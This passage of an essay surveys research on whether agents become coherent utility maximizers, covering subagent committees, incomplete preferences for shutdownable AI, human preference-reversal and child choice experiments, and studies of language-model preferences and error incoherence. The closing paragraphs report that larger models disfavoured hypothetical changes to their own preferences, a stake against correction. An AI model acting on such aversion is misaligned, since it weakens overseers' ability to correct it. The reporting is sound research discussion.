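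A commenter asked how the committee would choose between pepperoni and mushroom if it had no pizza. It will get one of them and then refuse to swap it for the other, so its choices depend on how the situation arose. The reply was that the choice depends on how the committee works inside, not only on its preferences. Wentworth's main example of such a system is a financial market. Traders make only the trades they want, but the market as a whole can behave differently at the same prices, depending on which traders hold the wealth.

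### Whether the gaps would close

Four years later Wentworth changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?*, he and a co-author argue that a committee with gaps in its preferences can do better by filling them. In their example, John and David share a pizza and receive a few random offers to exchange it for another. Either can veto an exchange. Their utilities are as follows.

| Topping | John | David |
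|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. They could agree in advance to give up these two vetoes, which would give the pair a complete ranking, with sausage first, followed by pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

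The agreement might be unfair if one kind of offer came up more often than the other, so *Why Not Subagents?* makes it random. John and David each give up their veto with some probability, chosen so that they get anchovy as often as before. Suppose the agreement turns a tenth of their evenings from mushroom to anchovy and another tenth from anchovy to pepperoni. On average, John loses 0.1 from the first change and gains 0.2 from the second, while David gains 0.2 from the first and loses 0.1 from the second. Each is 0.1 better off, because the net effect is to replace mushroom with pepperoni on a tenth of their evenings.

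The general claim is that whenever an agent prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either of them, it can fill in the missing preferences, perhaps at random, so that it gets B more often and A less often. If no such case remains, a utility function can represent the agent's preferences. So an agent that keeps making these improvements ends up maximizing utility.

The apple agent has the same problem. Suppose it can buy an apple for $1.40 and then sell it for $1.60, gaining 20 cents whatever an apple is worth. It misses this profit because it considers each trade separately, and its rule forbids both the purchase, which is a loss if apples are worth $1, and the sale, which is a loss if they are worth $2.

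*Why Not Subagents?* lists several weak points in its own argument. John and David ignore the future when they trade but plan for it when they make their agreement. That is odd for two people, though less odd if a designer or a training process sets the preferences beforehand. They also need similar beliefs about which offers will come, or there may be no probabilities they would both accept. And negotiations can fail even when an agreement would benefit everyone.

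The philosophers Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen argue that an agent can avoid dominated strategies without filling the gaps in its preferences, if it follows a different rule for choosing. Thornley's rule is never to choose an option that is worse than one you have already turned down. In his example, someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and adding a dollar to the egg doesn't change that. They could swap the egg and the dollar for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, losing a dollar for nothing. Their preferences don't require the second swap, and Thornley's rule forbids it because they have already turned down the egg with the dollar, so they keep the album.

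Thornley shows that this rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences if those preferences are transitive and contain no cycles, and if the agent knows which trades are coming and can reason backward from them. Such an agent would avoid any situation where every option is worse than something available now, because it would see the situation coming.

The condition about knowing the trades matters because John and David's offers are random. An apple agent that knows it can buy at $1.40 and sell at $1.60 can commit to both trades and take the 20 cents without deciding what an apple is worth. If the sale is uncertain, then on the $1 valuation the agent gains 20 cents if the sale happens and loses 40 cents if it doesn't, so it should buy only if the chance of a sale is at least two in three. On the $2 valuation, it should buy in any case. An agent that buys only when both valuations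 favor it will therefore pass up some purchases that a fixed price of $1.50 would allow. Thornley's rule protects it from losing the dollar but does not secure every gain that a complete ranking might bring.

Thornley also points out that the complete class theorem, on which Yudkowsky relied, assumes complete preferences, so it can't show that an agent with gaps in its preferences has to close them. *Why Not Subagents?* was a response to Thornley's proposal to use incomplete preferences in building an AI that lets people shut it down. A designer with that aim might want to keep the gaps even if the AI could trade more profitably without them.

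## Whether people and AI models become more coherent

Grace had the impression that people become more coherent over time, rather than less coherent or a random mixture. She wanted an explanation that would also apply to alien AI minds. Researchers have since tested how consistently adults, children and language models make choices, but they have not all defined consistency the same way.

### A student and two bets

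The psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic recorded an interview with a college student who had just ranked two bets in two incompatible ways. Bet A gave him an 11 in 36 chance of winning 1,600 points, and otherwise he would lose 150. Bet B gave him a 35 in 36 chance of winning 400 points, and otherwise he would lose 100. On average, A is worth about 385 points and B about 386. He took B all three times he had to choose between them, but he priced A at 500 to 650 points and B at 400.

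Many people choose a safe bet over a long shot but then put a higher price on the long shot, a pattern economists call preference reversal. Far fewer make the opposite mistake, so carelessness alone doesn't explain the pattern.

Lichtenstein tried and failed to persuade the student that his answers were irrational. She then walked him through a money pump, in which he would pay 550 points for A, swap it for B because he preferred B, and sell B back to her for 401. Before they reached the last trade, he noticed that he was losing money. He lost 149 points in one round, and conceded that he might change something.

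He disliked the loss and understood its cause, but he couldn't find a change he believed in. If he priced A below 400, it would be "just to make myself look rational", because he thought A was worth more than that. He also wouldn't be happier playing A than B. The changes he considered would all have made him more coherent, but Lichtenstein was pressing him to remove the conflict, so his case is weak evidence of which way he would have moved on his own.

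### People who really lost money

The student lost his points only in conversation, but Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, imposed real losses. As Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007) describe the design in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, anyone whose choices conflicted with their prices had to make a cycle of trades that cost them money. When the same bets were repeated, people quickly learned to give answers that nobody could exploit. They also learned to avoid these losses with new pairs of bets. Coherence here meant only that a person's choice between two bets agreed with the prices they put on them.

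This is the clearest case of people becoming more consistent because of a loss. But they might have kept their old preferences and only learned which answers were safe.

Two later experiments, which Loomes and colleagues also summarize, suggest that this was not the whole explanation. In 2003 Cherry, Crocker and Shogren found that people who had been through a money pump were also more consistent in hypothetical choices, where they had nothing to lose, including some that involved a chance of seeing a grizzly bear. People mostly lowered their price for the long shot. In 2007 Cherry and Shogren found the same effects when they explained money pumps with made-up examples, without taking anyone's money. Afterwards people also offered less for other unlikely prizes, even when they weren't making a choice that the price could contradict.

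Someone who only wanted to hide a conflict would have no need to do that. Perhaps they decided they had been overpricing long shots, as the student arguably was when he priced a bet worth 385 points at 550. Or they may just have picked up a habit of bidding low. Either way, people could learn the lesson without losing anything, so it may matter more that they understand how they would lose than that they actually lose.

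People seldom learn this lesson in everyday markets because, as Loomes and colleagues point out, hardly anybody except a con artist leads a consumer through a circle of losing trades. They therefore ran repeated markets in which nobody exploited the participants. They tracked preference reversal and also people's usual tendency to demand much more to give something up than they would pay to get it. The gap between buying and selling prices shrank as the markets went on, but preference reversal did not decrease.

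If the apple agent trades only when both of its valuations favor the trade, it has the same gap and misses good trades because of it. Loomes and colleagues consider the idea that people learn from markets because their errors cost them money, as a missed bargain does. But many errors cost nothing. A bidder who offers more than an item is worth to them, but less than the market price, doesn't buy it and so loses nothing. An inconsistency can therefore persist through a lot of trading if no one makes its cost clear.

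### Snacks and trading cards

In *GARP for Kids* (2001), Harbaugh, Krause and Berry compared people of different ages. They gave each participant 11 lists of snack bundles, made up of juice boxes and bags of chips, and asked them to circle the best bundle on each list. The experimenters then picked one list and gave the participant the bundle they had circled on it.

GARP, the generalized axiom of revealed preference, tests whether some utility function could explain a set of choices. Suppose that on one list you take 3 juices and 2 bags of chips when you could have had 2 juices and 4 bags. On another, you take 2 juices and 3 bags when you could have had 4 juices and 2 bags. If more is always better, your first choice means you like 3 juices and 2 bags more than 2 juices and 3 bags, and your second choice means the opposite. Without the assumption that more is better, an observer could explain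 the choices away, as Shah did with the pizza trades.

| Group | People | Average violations (of 11) | With no violations | Budget wasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second graders, about 7 | 31 | 4.3 | 26% | 7% |
| Sixth graders, about 11 | 42 | 2.1 | 62% | 4% |
| Undergraduates, about 21 | 55 | 2.0 | 65% | 6% |
| Simulated random choices | – | 8.3 | 2% | 25% |

Even the youngest children did much better than chance. The number of violations halved between ages 7 and 11 and then stayed the same, so Grace's impression fits childhood better than the following ten years. The last column estimates how much of their budget people wasted by choosing inconsistently. This hardly differs between age groups, even though the second graders had more violations than the undergraduates. Among the 37 sixth graders for whom Harbaugh and colleagues had maths scores, those with higher scores had slightly fewer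 violations, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

These results don't show people becoming more coherent because of a loss. No participant lost anything or was told that their choices conflicted, and the 7- and 11-year-olds were different children. Growing up or going to school is a more likely explanation. Participants could go back over their answers, and the second graders who changed more of them had fewer violations, which is a small hint of self-correction. Changing answers didn't help the older groups.

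Harbaugh and colleagues had first tried the test on economics graduate students and professors, who knew the theory behind it. They said afterwards that they had cared more about avoiding embarrassing violations than about getting the snacks they liked. Most chose a bundle at the extreme end of each list, because they knew this guaranteed consistency. Trying to be coherent for this reason made their choices a poor guide to which snacks they wanted.

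List and Millimet (2004), in *The Market*, tried to separate the effect of growing up from the effect of trading experience. They gave nearly the same test to 277 young people, mostly between 6 and 18, at a shopping mall that was hosting a sports card show. Those who already traded cards averaged fewer than two violations, against about 4.5 for those who didn't. But consistent children may be more drawn to trading, so List and Millimet gave some of the non-traders about $25 worth of cards and memorabilia, alternating hourly between giving and not giving. Seven months later, they retested those who came back, using gum and candy bars in place of the chips and juice.

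Of the 104 who returned, 40 had received the gift and traded at least some of it. They made an average of 1.93 fewer violations than before, while the 23 who had received nothing and stayed out of the market made 0.09 more. A gap that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. Of the 40, the 19 who had become regular traders accounted for most of the improvement, with 3.58 fewer violations each, while the 21 who only got rid of their gifts improved by 0.43. Each additional year of age was by itself associated with about half a violation fewer.

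The regulars had chosen to become regulars, though. When List and Millimet based their estimate on who had been offered the gift, the effect of trading was smaller and they could no longer distinguish it from zero. So trading may make children more consistent about candy, but the experiment doesn't establish that it does. It also doesn't show whether the traders learned from bad deals or just from practice in comparing things.

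### Language models choosing between pairs

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models a similar question. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, global poverty falling by 10%, or a group of AIs gaining citizenship in Japan. Each model saw two at a time and had to say which it preferred, "A" or "B". In most experiments they asked each question ten times. They also swapped the order of the options, so that a model that always answered "A" would be counted as having no preference. Since 500 outcomes make almost 125,000 pairs, they concentrated on the pairs likely to be most informative.

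They then looked for a utility function that fitted the answers. Each outcome x gets an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), to allow for answers that vary. The probability that the model picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) ),

where Φ converts a number into a probability using the bell curve. If x averages one point more than y and both have a spread of 0.5, the fraction is about 1.41 and the model should pick x about 92% of the time. When numbers like these correctly predict choices that played no part in the fitting, the preferences are coherent in roughly the sense Yudkowsky had in mind.

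Mazeika and colleagues found that the fit improved steadily as models became more capable, as measured by MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They also checked sets of three outcomes for circular preferences like the pizza buyer's. Random answers would form a circle a quarter of the time, but the largest models' answers did so less than 1% of the time.

The trend extended to gambles. In larger models, the utility of a 50% chance of $100, inferred from the model's choices, was closer to the average of the utilities of $100 and nothing. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues could also predict the utilities from the models' internal activity, more accurately in larger models. This partly answers Ngo's complaint that nobody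 can say what it means for a real agent to have a utility function, but researchers may be able to predict a utility from a model's activity even if the model doesn't use it to decide.

These findings cover models from early 2025 and before, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, which newer systems have since overtaken. The test also can't easily detect the preference gaps that Wentworth and Thornley discuss, because the model must answer "A" or "B". Someone with no preference between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album would have to name one anyway, and might look indifferent. To find the gap, an experimenter would have to add a dollar to the egg and see whether the answers shifted.

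The test also compares a model's choices only with its other choices, so a low rate of circles doesn't rule out answers that depend on how a question is asked. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, but the same model may deny valuing one country's people above another's if someone asks it outright. The student had much the same trouble with his two bets.

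Models whose choices are less often circular may still be moving toward another kind of incoherence. Mazeika and colleagues offered models $1,000 now or another sum after a delay of one to 60 months. As models got larger, the value they placed on later money more closely followed a hyperbolic curve, which drops steeply at first and then flattens. People tend to discount this way too, and it can make them change their minds just because time has passed. Suppose an agent divides any sum by 1 + 0.2n when it is n months away. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,100 next month, which is worth only $917 to it. But it prefers $1,100 in 13 months, worth $306, to $1,000 in 12 months, worth $294. If it still discounts this way a year later, it will want the $1,000 instead, so somebody could charge it once to switch to the later sum and again to switch back. Nobody tested this trade on the models.

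### Errors that change from one attempt to the next

In 2023 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who now works at Anthropic, published a survey of how intelligent and how coherent people judge various animals, humans, organizations and machine learning models to be. Marginal Revolution's *Are smarter entities more coherent?* (2023) quoted his conclusion that smarter entities tend to be less coherent. He inferred that a superhuman AI was unlikely to pursue one wrong goal relentlessly, and might instead be a "hot mess", like humans. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* objected that developers make AI very differently from how humans and animals came about, so the pattern need not carry over. Its author wasn't reassured by the thought of an incoherent superintelligence either.

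Sohl-Dickstein later worked with Hägele, Gema and colleagues to measure coherence rather than rely on judgements of it. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), they gave frontier models the same task repeatedly and separated the models' errors into bias, the error that remains after averaging over all the attempts, and variance, the scatter of the attempts around that average. Their measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the total error that comes from variance.

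Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. A model that answers 12 every time has an average squared error of 4, all of it bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half has the same average squared error, but all of it is variance, so its error-incoherence is 1.

Hägele and colleagues found that the longer models spent reasoning and taking actions, the more incoherent their failures became, in every task and frontier model they measured. The effect of model size varied between experiments, and they concluded that making models larger probably won't be enough to eliminate error-incoherence. They did the research in the summer of 2025, so these results too predate the current models.

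The LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* called this definition of incoherence uninteresting, and complained that the paper and its publicity switched between it and the ordinary meaning of the word. The pizza buyer shows how much the two meanings can differ. Someone who goes round the same circle every evening and loses the same penny makes the same error each time, so the error is all bias and by this measure they are not incoherent. Conversely, a model that fails a programming task in a different way each time need not have conflicting preferences.

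In a reply to the post, a member of the research team accepted much of this. The researcher said that the word "coherence" had confused readers and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been more precise. The team had not studied how few errors models make, or whether the errors within a single attempt resemble one another. The researcher also agreed that some of the writing had overstated the implications.

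Other critics went further. *Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* argues that the experiments can't support conclusions about the models, because a plausible explanation unrelated to the models would also fit the results. *The Hot Mess Paper Conflates Three Distinct Failure Modes* accepts the observation about long reasoning but argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure, with different causes and remedies. If so, a developer couldn't tell from a rising score what to fix.

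### How both results can be right

Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models have more coherent preferences, while Hägele and colleagues doubt that scale will get rid of incoherence. Both can be right. A chess player may always prefer a win to a draw and a draw to a loss, and still lose each game through a different blunder. Mazeika and colleagues tested something like the player's ranking of results, while Hägele and colleagues tested something like the blunders.

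The tasks differ as well. Choosing between two options takes a single letter, while two attempts at a long piece of reasoning can diverge at many points. The studies also treat repeated answers differently. If a model sometimes values an apple at $1 and sometimes at $2, the fitted utilities treat this as noise around a single price, whereas Hägele and colleagues measured that kind of variation. Averaging can't be the whole explanation, since the larger models in *Utility Engineering* also gave steadier answers when asked the same question again.

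Finally, error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. If a model's squared bias and variance are both 4, half of its error is variance. If a better model has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 2, its total error is 3 instead of 8, but two thirds of that is variance, so its failures are rarer or smaller but less predictable.

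The argument about dangerous AI requires a machine that ranks outcomes consistently and acts on that ranking over long stretches of work. *Utility Engineering* gives good evidence that the ranking becomes more consistent, at least in short answers. Its evidence that models act on their rankings is weaker, since even the largest models may not have chosen their own top-ranked option in as many as four out of ten open-ended questions.

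Neither study tests whether an agent that notices its own inconsistency changes itself to remove it. Mazeika and colleagues compared smaller models with larger ones, much as Harbaugh and colleagues compared younger children with older ones. Developers trained the larger models separately, so their greater consistency came from that training and not from small models correcting their own circular preferences.

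Chu and Chu's experiment suggests a possible test for AI models. Researchers could find circular preferences in a model's choices, let the model lose something because of them, and give it a way to change its later choices, such as lasting notes to itself or some control over its training data. They could then check new choices to see whether the conflict had shrunk, grown or moved to other choices.

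The model might not want to change. Mazeika and colleagues also asked models to rank futures in which one of their present preferences had flipped. Larger models were more averse to these futures, especially when the flipped preference was strong. The models only ranked hypothetical changes, and none resisted a real one. But removing a circle means reversing at least one preference in it, and a model that dislikes such reversals might prefer to keep the circle.
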